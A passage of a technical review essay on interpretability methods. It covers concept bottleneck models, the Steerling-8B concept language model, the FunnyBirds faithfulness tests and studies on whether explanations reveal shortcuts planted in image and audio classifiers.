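A post-hoc concept bottleneck keeps the original classifier's backbone but replaces its final predictor, and it trains the new predictor on the true labels instead of the original's outputs. Despite its name, it is therefore not a post-hoc explanation of the original classifier. On CIFAR-100, the original classified 70.1% of images correctly and the concept-only model 52.0%, so they must have disagreed on at least 18.1% of the images.

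A concept bottleneck built on an existing network's backbone can mislead a developer who is trying to diagnose the original network. Suppose the pneumonia network relies on the metal token in the corner of the x-ray, and the developer builds a bottleneck with concepts such as "fluid" and "enlarged heart". The new model may have no concept for the token and may not use it. The developer might then have a better model, but would have no evidence about the one the hospital is using. The developer could also wrongly conclude that a network uses the token. If "metal token" is added as a concept, the new predictor may give it a large weight because the token predicts the label, even if the original network ignored it.

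The concept vectors do show that the backbone's features contain information about the token. To find out whether the original predictor uses that information, the developer has to change the information and run the original model again. The developer could also train the concept predictor to copy the original's outputs, but it would then be an approximation of the original, and Rudin's objection would apply to every case where the two disagree.

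### Concepts from language models

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for people to label concepts. It uses GPT-3, a language model, to suggest the concepts and CLIP to detect them. CLIP has two parts, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors.

The researchers ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They delete suggestions that are too long, too close to a class name, too similar to another suggestion, or absent from the training images according to CLIP. They then calculate how well every remaining concept matches every training image:

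P(i, j) = CLIP vector of image i · CLIP vector of concept j

Next, they train a linear layer on the backbone so that each of its units is active for the same images as its concept. They standardise and cube both sets of values before comparing them, which makes strong matches count for more: standardised values of 1 and 3 become 1 and 27. They drop any concept whose similarity is below 0.45 on new images. Finally, they train a sparse linear predictor with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

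The model for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, had 4,505 concepts. The table shows accuracy on five datasets. The middle column gives the accuracy of an ordinary network whose last layer is equally sparse.

| Dataset | Standard network | Sparse last layer, no concepts | Label-free concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
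| Birds | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

The label-free models were 2.4 to 5.0 percentage points less accurate than the standard networks. On three of the datasets, sparsity alone reduced accuracy by more than that, so the concepts don't appear to be the main cause of the loss there. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) still list the accuracy gap among the field's main problems, and try to narrow it by training the concept model to imitate an unrestricted classifier on the same backbone.

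Automatic labels can also be wrong in unexpected ways. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) tested whether three vision-language models could judge how red an image was. They coloured a handwritten digit in steadily stronger shades and had the models compare the images in pairs. The models usually disagreed with one another and often ranked the shades wrongly. For two of them, the answer could depend on which image came first. One model's internal image features contained the correct order, which the researchers recovered by matching each image to a set of sorted examples. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had already warned that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for.

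### High accuracy with meaningless concepts

A small accuracy gap is encouraging only if the model uses its concepts. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts in a label-free concept bottleneck with random strings of letters in one version and terms from Roman law in another. Both versions were still more than 85% accurate on 100 categories of ImageNet photographs.

This is possible because both layers after the backbone are linear. If W₁ turns the features into concept values and W₂ turns those into class scores, the result is

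W₂W₁f(x) = Wf(x)

which is just an ordinary linear classifier. Suppose the backbone has two features, a and b, and two meaningless concepts have the values p = a + b and q = a − b. The final layer can recover a as (p + q)/2 and b as (p − q)/2, then classify the image as if the concepts weren't there.

Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step to the concept predictor so that the two layers are no longer equivalent to a single layer. They report that the choice of concepts then affects accuracy, as it should. However, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain assumptions a flexible enough label predictor can undo a reversible step and recover the original features from random concepts. It also reports that on CIFAR-100, models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of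 random ones. *Clarity* (2026) notes that a concept model can be sparse and almost perfectly accurate while none of the concepts it selects is correct. It combines the measures with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested the concepts directly on simple synthetic images whose shape, colour and texture they knew. The task was to classify images of a single object into 36 classes. They learned the concepts from four kinds of image and measured accuracy with two label predictors. One was trained on the model's own concept values. The other applied the true rule connecting concepts to classes, so it could succeed only if the concept values were right.

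| Images used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on those images | Concept accuracy on task images | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Visually unlike the task | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

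The last row is the most worrying. A developer who checked the concepts on the images used to learn them would find them 98% accurate, and the finished model would classify every object correctly. Yet the concept values were so poor on the task images that the true rule was right only 21% of the time. The trained predictor had evidently learned to decode them. This is a direct warning about borrowing concepts from another dataset, which is how the post-hoc method saves on labels. (The second row is odd, since the true rule did well despite a concept accuracy of 0.70. The concept vectors pointed in almost exactly the right direction, so perhaps the values were only shifted.)

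Labels from vision-language models also did badly. With CLIP's labels, the true rule was right 54% of the time. With labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text descriptions, it was right 4% of the time, barely above chance. Flipping a quarter of the correct labels at random still left it right 98% of the time. Random mistakes largely cancel out in training, but if a labelling model consistently reports a boat whenever it detects water, the concept called "boat" will come to mean "water".

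These were coloured shapes on white backgrounds, unlike the photographs that such labelling models are trained on, so the failures are probably worse than usual. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell the concept images from the task images. The more easily it separated them, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9. A hospital could run this test on its own x-rays without labelling any concepts in them.

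### Interpretable language models

Text raises the same difficulty as images on a larger scale, because no short list of concepts covers everything that people write about. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs tackle this with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept layer built in from the start. It learns by filling in masked words. Before it predicts a word, it rewrites its internal state as the sum of three parts:

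state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts have names, and the model discovers the unknown ones during training. The final layer is linear, so each possible word's score is an exact sum of contributions from the three parts.

An automatic system produced more than 33,000 named concepts and used them to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which human annotators could not have done. In a small check, people who looked at the words most associated with each concept found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and an incoherent list in 17%. In a blind comparison, they rated the system's names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50.

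The design aims to meet Madsen and colleagues' two conditions for faithfulness, agreement and validity. Agreement follows because a word's score is the sum of the concepts' contributions. If a concept contributes 0.3, removing it from the concept layer lowers the score by exactly 0.3. Validity requires that the changes used to test an explanation be of a kind included in the model's training. Masking a word qualifies because training included masked words throughout.

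After the main training run, steering the model by adding a concept's vector to its earlier layers often failed for less common concepts, and about a third of concepts never became active however strongly the researchers added their vectors. The researchers then included such additions in a further stage of training. The average score for how strongly the requested concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06.

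Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. The comparison doesn't show how much the concepts affected Steerling-8B's score, because the models also differ in their data and training, and nobody trained an otherwise identical model without concepts.

In smaller experiments that come closer to a fair test, Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that concepts reduce performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. The models with concepts improved faster with scale, though the researchers attribute some of this to a disadvantage for the smallest models. The concept layer made up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's.

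It is less clear how much of Steerling-8B the named concepts explain. Madsen and colleagues report that 87.6% of the total contribution to its predictions comes from concepts, but this figure includes the unknown concepts, which outnumber the named ones by three to one. They also kept the residual because removing it made the model noticeably less capable. Barbiero and colleagues analysed the named concepts separately and found that predictions depended mainly on about 500 of them (1.5%), which is still far more than a person could check for each word.

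### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero and colleagues argue that a model can be both fully accurate and interpretable, so the trade-off between the two results from poor design. Their Standard Interpretable Model is a general theory rather than a particular network. Under this theory, a model's concepts should rank examples as the user would, its predictions should depend only on those concepts, and it should combine them in a way the user can follow.

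They accept that these requirements can lose information. Let Z be the input, C the concepts, Ŷ the interpretable prediction and Y the correct answer. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

where I is mutual information, as in the leakage scores. Concepts computed from an x-ray cannot contain more information about the diagnosis than the x-ray does, and a simple formula may not use everything in the concepts.

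Their solution is a residual path with two restrictions, isolation and consistency. Isolation means the residual cannot affect how the interpretable part learns. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' residual already satisfies this, since they train it last. Consistency means changing a concept has the same effect whether the residual is on or off. In the knee example, where the bone spur score has a weight of 0.4, correcting a false score from 2 to 0 should lower the grade by 0.8 in both cases.

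Consistency makes a correction's effect predictable but not necessarily helpful. If the residual has already compensated for a missed bone spur, a radiologist who marks the spur as present will cause the model to count it twice.

Barbiero and colleagues trained very small language models, with 4 to 10 million parameters, on simple stories with 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. A model with only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and their isolated version did best among the interpretable models. The results support the claim that such models come close to ordinary ones, but not the claim in the paper's summary that they match them.

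Restricting the residual made the concepts matter more. With an unrestricted residual, changing a concept had about a third of the effect it had in the concept-only model. Making the residual isolated and consistent roughly doubled that effect.

When the researchers switched this residual off, perplexity rose to around the level of the concept-only model, so the model's accuracy still depended on a part that people can't read. Calling the trade-off an artefact seems too strong for tasks like this one, where the available concepts leave out most of what the model needs. The design still gives developers a practical way to look for shortcuts that have no concept of their own, by switching the residual off, running the model again and inspecting the inputs whose predictions change.

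## Faithfulness of both kinds on the same tests

The faithfulness of built-in and post-hoc explanations is hard to compare because they come in different forms. A heatmap gives every pixel a number, a prototype network pairs patches of two images, and a concept bottleneck gives a value for a concept such as "black wing", which may not show where in the image the evidence was. A shared test has to convert all of these into one form and needs an independent way to find out what the model relies on.

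Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, tested the faithfulness of both kinds of explanation on computer-generated birds with five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They designed several versions of each part, giving 2,592 possible birds, and picked 50 at random as species. They can redraw any bird without its beak, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, and measure how much the network's score for the species falls.

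They then convert each explanation into a score for every part and a list of important parts. For a heatmap, they add up the pixel scores inside each part. For ProtoPNet, they multiply each prototype's similarity by its weight and assign the result to the rectangle the network shows the user. They warn that other conversions are possible and that comparisons between different types of explanation need caution.

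### Deleting one part

Suppose a network gives the correct species a score of 10, and a heatmap divides the credit as in the last column.

| Part removed | New score | Actual drop | Heatmap's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4 | 6 | 30% |
| Wings | 7 | 3 | 40% |
| Tail | 8 | 2 | 15% |
| Feet | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Eyes | 9.8 | 0.2 | 5% |

The correctness test compares how the last two columns rank the parts. The heatmap swaps the beak and the wings, so the rank correlation is 0.9. Hesse and colleagues rescale correlations to run from 0 to 1, so the score is 0.95. An explanation unrelated to the actual drops would score about 0.5.

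The completeness checks test the explanation's list of important parts. If the list is "beak and wings", a bird with only those parts should get the same prediction, and a bird without them should get a different one. A third check compares the list with the sets of parts that are enough to identify the species. An explanation that lists every part could pass most of these checks, so a fourth check penalises the inclusion of parts that hardly matter, such as the eyes in this example.

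Contrastivity measures whether an explanation changes with the species being explained. Suppose this bird shares its beak and tail with one other species, and its wings and feet with another. An explanation of the evidence for the first species should give the beak and tail more credit than an explanation for the second does. Guessing would score about 0.5 on this test too.

### The results, and a correction

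Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The table shows six of them.

| Explanation | Kind | Backbone | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Built-in | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | Post-hoc | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| B-cos | Built-in | Modified ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
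| Integrated Gradients | Post-hoc | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | Post-hoc | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet | Built-in | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

BagNet had the highest mean score. It applies a linear classifier to small patches of the image, so its heatmap closely reflects the calculation that produces the prediction. However, its lead over the best post-hoc results was only 0.04, and retraining a network could change the mean by as much as 0.039. ProtoPNet, another built-in method, had one of the lowest means, so these results don't favour either family as a whole.

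The methods were generally weakest on correctness. The best score was 0.79, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.58. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be bad at ranking parts, or that a single number per part may be too simple to describe the network.

I think the test may also be too simple, since it removes one part at a time. For example, a model might approve a loan applicant who has a high income, a clean record and collateral. It would still approve her if either the clean record or the collateral were removed, but not if both were. Single deletions would rank these two features level with a postcode that the model ignores. SHAP gives the clean record and the collateral positive scores, and would do worse on the test as a result.

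ProtoPNet's correctness score of 0.24 is worse than guessing, so it tended to rank the parts in the wrong order. Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 of the image patches that ProtoPNet had matched with prototypes. Only 51% touched the same body part as their prototype, 26.3% touched no part at all, and 18.5% contained four or five parts. A user who saw these pairs would often be unable to tell what the two patches had in common, like the users of the bird classifier that compared birds with cars.

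Much of the poor correctness score came from the rectangles. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) repeated the tests with maps of the similarity scores instead, and correctness rose from 0.24 to 0.73. Contrastivity rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, which is still no better than guessing. The score for naming enough parts to identify the species fell from 0.93 to 0.58, because the rectangles had covered so much of the bird that nearly every part counted as important. The original scores therefore partly measured a picture that ProtoPNet draws after making its prediction. *SIC* (2025), which presents another classifier with built-in explanations, still lists the old correctness score of 0.24 for ProtoPNet.

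### Counterfactual swaps

Hesse and colleagues also tested a counterfactual method for images, which replaces parts of the classifier's internal features for one bird image with parts from another until the prediction changes. The swap makes sense to a person only if it exchanges matching body parts, such as one beak for another.

| Difference between the two birds | Mismatched swaps, same viewpoint | Mismatched swaps, different viewpoints |
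|---|---|---|
| One part | 1.65 | 1.30 |
| Several parts | 2.75 | 2.62 |

When two birds differ only in their beaks, one swap should be enough, yet the method made more than one mismatched swap on average. These swaps change the network's prediction, so they are faithful to the model in the same sense as DiCE's counterfactuals, but a person would not recognise them as changes to the bird.

### What the birds have not tested

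The 2023 study included LIME but not SHAP, Anchors, DiCE or concept bottlenecks. It represented LIME's explanations as maps that mark each pixel as important or not, so LIME received zeros for correctness and contrastivity by default.

*Tell me why* (2025) extends the tests to newer prototype models and adds a check on whether small amounts of noise change the part a prototype matches. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) removes parts from tables and time series as well as images, which should make it easier to test SHAP on the kind of data it usually explains.

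For concept bottlenecks, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes between correcting a predicted concept and editing the input so that the concept appears or disappears. Correcting a concept only tests the label predictor. Editing the input also tests whether the concept predictor responds to the concept itself, which is closer to removing the beak from an image of a bird. *FunnyNodules* (2025) provides artificial lung nodules with adjustable attributes, but warns that results on them don't transfer directly to real scans. No single benchmark seems to cover all five methods yet.

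### Is a bird without a beak a fair test?

A network trained only on complete birds may change its output because a missing beak is unfamiliar, which would violate Madsen and colleagues' validity condition. The problem is worse in tests that blank out pixels, since photographs rarely contain scattered grey dots.

Hesse and colleagues deal with the problem during training by removing between zero and five random parts from the birds in half of the training images, so the training data already includes birds without beaks, for example. They count every species that has all the remaining parts as a correct answer. Earlier researchers had filled in deleted areas with an image generator, or trained text classifiers on similarly altered text, but Hesse and colleagues say that neither approach makes the training and test images match exactly.

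The test works only on specially trained networks. A hospital would have to retrain its existing pneumonia classifier before testing it, and the retrained classifier may not have the same fault.

Another approach is to replace a feature instead of deleting it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) generates pairs of realistic bird images that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or a spotted breast, with the same pose and background. Both images show a complete bird, so the changed image is a less unusual input for the network than one with a feature deleted, though an image generator could also change something else. The paper uses the pairs to test a post-hoc method for finding concepts inside networks, but they would also work for testing concept bottlenecks.

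### Do rankings carry over to other networks?

In the FunnyBirds results, Grad-CAM's mean score was 0.86 on one backbone and 0.69 on another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) examined this variation between backbones more systematically, with 13 post-hoc methods, eight backbones and 1,000 real photographs. The methods included GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks.

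One test checks whether the highest-scoring pixel of a heatmap falls inside a box around the object. The ranking of the methods varied between backbones, with an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order on every backbone. The correlation fell to 0.17 between ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and EfficientViT-B2, a newer transformer. Grad-CAM's highest pixel landed in the box 98% of the time on ResNet-50 but 55% on EfficientViT-B2, below the rate of about 61% for a random point. GradientSHAP's rate ranged from 65% to 92% across the eight backbones.

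A developer shouldn't choose an explanation method because it did well on someone else's network. Testing whether a heatmap finds the object is also different from testing whether it is faithful, since a faithful heatmap would miss the object if the network relied on a shortcut in the background.

Nishankar and colleagues also ran a standard faithfulness test, which blanks out small sets of pixels and checks whether the output changes as the heatmap implies. The average correlations all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.57). The low scores for all 13 methods may be mostly due to the test itself. It altered only 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image. Nishankar and colleagues had also removed the signs from the heatmap scores, so evidence against a class looked like evidence for it. Unlike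 the FunnyBirds networks, the networks in this test had not been specially trained on altered images. Nishankar and colleagues call for more realistic alterations.

### Agreement without access to the model

In *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations*, Mahya and Fürnkranz (2023) used only real, unaltered inputs. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and measured how often simpler models gave the same predictions, which they call fidelity. GLocalX, a post-hoc method, builds a set of rules by merging explanations of the forest's individual predictions. JRip learns its rules directly from the data, without access to the forest.

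| Dataset | GLocalX accuracy | JRip accuracy | GLocalX fidelity | JRip fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.762 | 0.839 | 0.942 | 0.957 |
| German credit | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.809 |
| NHANES I (mortality) | 0.788 | 0.823 | 0.819 | 0.838 |
| COMPAS | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.804 | 0.836 |

On all four datasets, JRip matched the forest more closely than the rules GLocalX built to explain it. JRip learned from 80% of each dataset, while GLocalX used a separate 20%. Still, the result supports Rudin's advice to try an interpretable model first.

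JRip agreed with the forest on 95.7% of the income data simply because both had learned to predict the same labels, and its rules were very different from those of GLocalX. This supports Rudin's point that matching a model's outputs is not enough to explain it.

In a second comparison, Mahya and Fürnkranz tested GA2M, an additive model that also allows pairs of features to interact, against MAPLE, a post-hoc method that fits a linear model around each input. They write that GA2M did better on every dataset, but in their own table MAPLE scored higher on accuracy for credit card fraud and on fidelity for bank marketing. They also averaged MAPLE's local weights into one global set, which removes the differences between inputs that a local method is meant to capture. Neither comparison included SHAP or Anchors.

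### SHAP and concepts on the same stars

*Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3* (Yin, 2026) compares SHAP with concept models more directly. The models sort 18,000 stars whose brightness changes over time into six types, using 12 measurements such as colour and period (the length of one brightness cycle). A random forest was right 99.8% of the time and the main concept model 94.4%. Yin describes the gap as accuracy given up to guarantee that the concept model uses only named quantities.

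In this experiment, however, the 12 measurements are both the inputs and the concepts, so the forest uses only named quantities too. The concept model is a small neural network whose hidden layers can combine the measurements, much as the forest's trees do. Another neural network with the same inputs and no concept layer reached 95.8%, so most of the gap seems to come from using a neural network instead of a forest.

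When Yin applied SHAP to the forest, period was the most important measurement. In the concept model, removing R31, which describes the shape of the brightness curve, reduced accuracy most, and period was not in the top three. The two rankings correlated at only 0.27. This doesn't show that either is unfaithful, because they describe different models and measure importance differently. R31 was also missing for three of the six types of star, and Yin filled the gaps with constants, so R31's value partly revealed a star's type. Among the three types with real R31 values, period ranked first in the concept model as well.

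Yin also argues that an astronomer can correct a concept and see the new prediction. SHAP does not offer this, but anyone can change one of the forest's inputs and run it again. In one test, random noise in all 12 measurements lowered the forest's accuracy to 30.6% and the concept model's to 62.6%. Yin calls the concept model's loss repairable, but restoring the forest's inputs would repair its predictions too. The noise can also create combinations of measurements that no star has, a problem it shares with deleting pixels.

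A smaller experiment with 2,500 stars is a better test of concepts, because the network had to learn them from the brightness curves. It classified 92.9% of the stars correctly. Adding noise to its concept values reduced this to 52.7%, and replacing all of them with the true values raised it only to 68.5%. The correction therefore recovered about 39% of the lost accuracy. Yin reports 73.7%, but that is the corrected accuracy divided by the original accuracy.

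The label predictor did far better with the network's own concept values than with the true ones. The predicted colours were close to the true colours, but the predicted R31 values accounted for only 37% of the variation in the true values. An astronomer who read "R31" in an explanation from this model would see a number that affected the prediction but often did not match the star's true R31.

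## Finding and repairing shortcuts

A developer who inherits a trained classifier usually doesn't know whether it relies on a shortcut, or which one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether post-hoc explanations help in this situation. Their example is an engineer who has to check a model for detecting knee arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the x-rays.

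### Planting a shortcut

The researchers planted shortcuts so that they knew what a good explanation should show. Their networks estimated age groups from hand x-rays, graded arthritis from knee x-rays or identified dog breeds. The researchers added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

The spurious score measures whether a network has learned such a shortcut. The researchers take images that lack the signal and that the network assigns to a class other than the one that had the signal in training. They add the signal to these images and calculate the share that switch to that class. If 180 of 200 images switch, the score is 0.9. They count a network as reliant on the signal if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

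A developer who already suspects a tag can calculate this score for any classifier without using an explanation method. Developers need explanations most when they don't know what to add to the images.

### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of post-hoc explanation. The first kind is heatmaps computed from the network's gradients, for which they tested four methods: input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The second, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept the user defines with example images. The third, influence functions, ranks the training images by their effect on a prediction. The study did not include SHAP, Anchors or DiCE.

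For heatmaps, the researchers used a standard measure of visual similarity. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four heatmap methods for the hand x-rays.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Better if | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Reliant network on an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
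| Unknown signal | Reliant and normal networks on an image without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Reliant and normal networks on an image with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the image contained it, but mostly missed the blur, even though the networks relied on both. They also tended to highlight the tag when the network didn't rely on it. For normal networks, similarity to the ideal map of the tag was still 0.46 to 0.61. So a developer who sees a bright tag in a heatmap can't conclude that the model uses it.

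Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown signal, but their results are less clear than that. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 on the unknown-signal measure, so the two networks' heatmaps did look different. But the heatmaps of two normal networks might differ just as much. The engineer also has only one network, so she has nothing to compare its heatmaps with.

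TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested them as concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It had trouble detecting the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results did not differ significantly between networks that relied on a shortcut and normal networks.

For an x-ray with a tag, influence functions tended to rank training x-rays with tags highly, but the developer has to choose a tagged x-ray and notice the pattern. Automatically checking what share of the top-ranked training images belong to the correct class could be misleading, because that share rose in the networks that relied on the tags, which makes a faulty network look healthier.

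SHAP might do better in one respect, because it can in principle reveal a shortcut in an image that lacks the signal. With a marginal value function, it replaces the corner of an untagged x-ray with corners from other x-rays. Suppose one x-ray in five has a tag, and the tag alone decides whether the output is 1 or 0. The untagged x-ray has an output of 0 and the average output is 0.2, so the corner gets a score of −0.2 even though nothing is there. The developer would still have to work out why an empty corner matters, and the effect could easily get lost among the estimated scores of thousands of pixels.

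### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of participants about possible spurious signals and did not tell the rest. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

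| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, reliant model | Told, normal model | Told, reliant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had not been told about the signals did not reject the reliant model, whichever method they used. Their median rating fell from 4 to 3 with SmoothGrad and TCAV, so these explanations may have raised some doubts. But a one-point difference is weak evidence here, because participants who had been told about the signals but saw no explanations rated the reliant model one point higher than the normal one. Among those who had been told, only the TCAV users rejected the reliant model.

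### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that post-hoc explanations often contain evidence of an unknown shortcut, even if people can't see it. They also criticised the earlier measures because replacing an ideal heatmap with random noise lowered the known-signal score only from 1.000 to 0.965, so a reader could easily mistake a useless method for a good one.

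Their alternative replaces the human user with a program. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a second classifier to predict from one explanation which group the network belonged to, using 70 networks of each kind for training and the other 30 for testing. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

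| Planted signal | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, flat shapes | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Stripe, flat shapes | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Noise, flat shapes | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Square, 3D shapes | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Stripe, 3D shapes | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Noise, 3D shapes | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps of 3D shapes revealed the shortcut almost every time, even for images without the signal from classes that never had it in training. The researchers could see nothing in those heatmaps that would let a person identify the faulty networks.

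These results are compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues, because one study measures the information in an explanation and the other measures what people do with it. But they don't give the engineer a usable tool. To train the second classifier, someone had to plant the same signal in 70 networks, so the signal was unknown only in the sense that the test images might not contain it. A hospital with one pneumonia classifier has no such collection of networks. The images were also very simple, and the best method for one set of shapes was not the best for the other.

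### Grouping many explanations

A person who looks at heatmaps one at a time may miss a pattern that is obvious across hundreds. SpRAy, a 2019 method, groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect each group. Recent systems automate more of this work.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, turned explanations of sound classifiers into short lists of words. They trained classifiers to recognise the sounds of applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. In one version of the training data for each sound, they paired it with a second sound, such as applause with laughter.

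Their method, published in September 2026, works in four steps:

1. Divide a clip into segments of a tenth of a second, mask different combinations of them, and estimate which ones affect the classifier's output most.
2. Silence everything except the most important 10% of the clip.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. Have a language model find up to five recurring concepts in each model's descriptions of 30 clips per class, and keep those that at least three of the six models support.

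To find out which shortcuts the classifiers had learned, the researchers tested them on clips without the second sound. Performance fell significantly for four classifiers. For liquids, where the second sound was speech, the average of recall on liquids and recall on all other sounds fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The exception was the dog classifier, which had not learned to rely on the ticking clock in its training clips.

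The method clearly exposed three of the four learned shortcuts, listing "laughter" for applause, "male speech" for cars and "speaking" for liquids. It described the background wind in the bird clips only as "continuous sound". For the dog classifier, it correctly listed nothing about clocks. This is an advance on the methods in the 2022 study because nobody had to suspect laughter beforehand, although five classifiers is a small test. The lists also contain mistakes, such as "explosion" for an applause classifier with no planted shortcut, because the models misidentified the clapping. A person still has to listen to the clips and decide which concepts are legitimate.

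For images, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) introduced OSCAR, which tests a suspected shortcut statistically over a whole dataset. It compares heatmaps from three networks: the classifier under investigation; one that predicts the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex; and a reference network trained for the original task on data balanced for that attribute.

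Let u, v and w be the rankings of image regions by the classifier, the attribute network and the reference network. The shortcut score is the correlation between u and v after removing what w predicts about each:

score = (r_uv − r_uw × r_vw) / √[(1 − r_uw²)(1 − r_vw²)]

where r_uv is the ordinary correlation between u and v, and so on. Suppose the classifier and the attribute network have a correlation of 0.4. If the reference network's correlation is 0.8 with the classifier and 0.5 with the attribute network, the score is 0. The apparent agreement came from regions that any good network would use.

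OSCAR averages over the dataset, which can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the scores for each image and group images with similar patterns. In one experiment, they trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which 90% of the patients with fluid were women and 90% of those without it were men. The maps of shortcut regions highlighted the breast shadow and areas below the lungs, while the maps for the real task highlighted the lungs. On all five datasets, the groups also helped predict where the classifier would make mistakes.

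The same maps can guide a repair without retraining. Achara and colleagues weakened the network's internal features in the shortcut regions and strengthened them in the task regions. For one chest x-ray network, the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups was 36.9 percentage points. One adjustment cut it by 12.8 points, and five rounds cut it by 20.3, with almost no change in overall accuracy. In another type of network, the same adjustment reduced the gap by only 0.1 points.

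On the x-ray task, the reference network trained on balanced data had a gap of about 10 points, compared with 16.6 for the repaired network. For that type of network, the reference did better than the repaired version on all five datasets. A developer with enough balanced data to train the reference could use it instead of repairing the existing model. The maps are more valuable to an auditor who has to explain what is wrong with the existing model.

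### Rejecting prototypes

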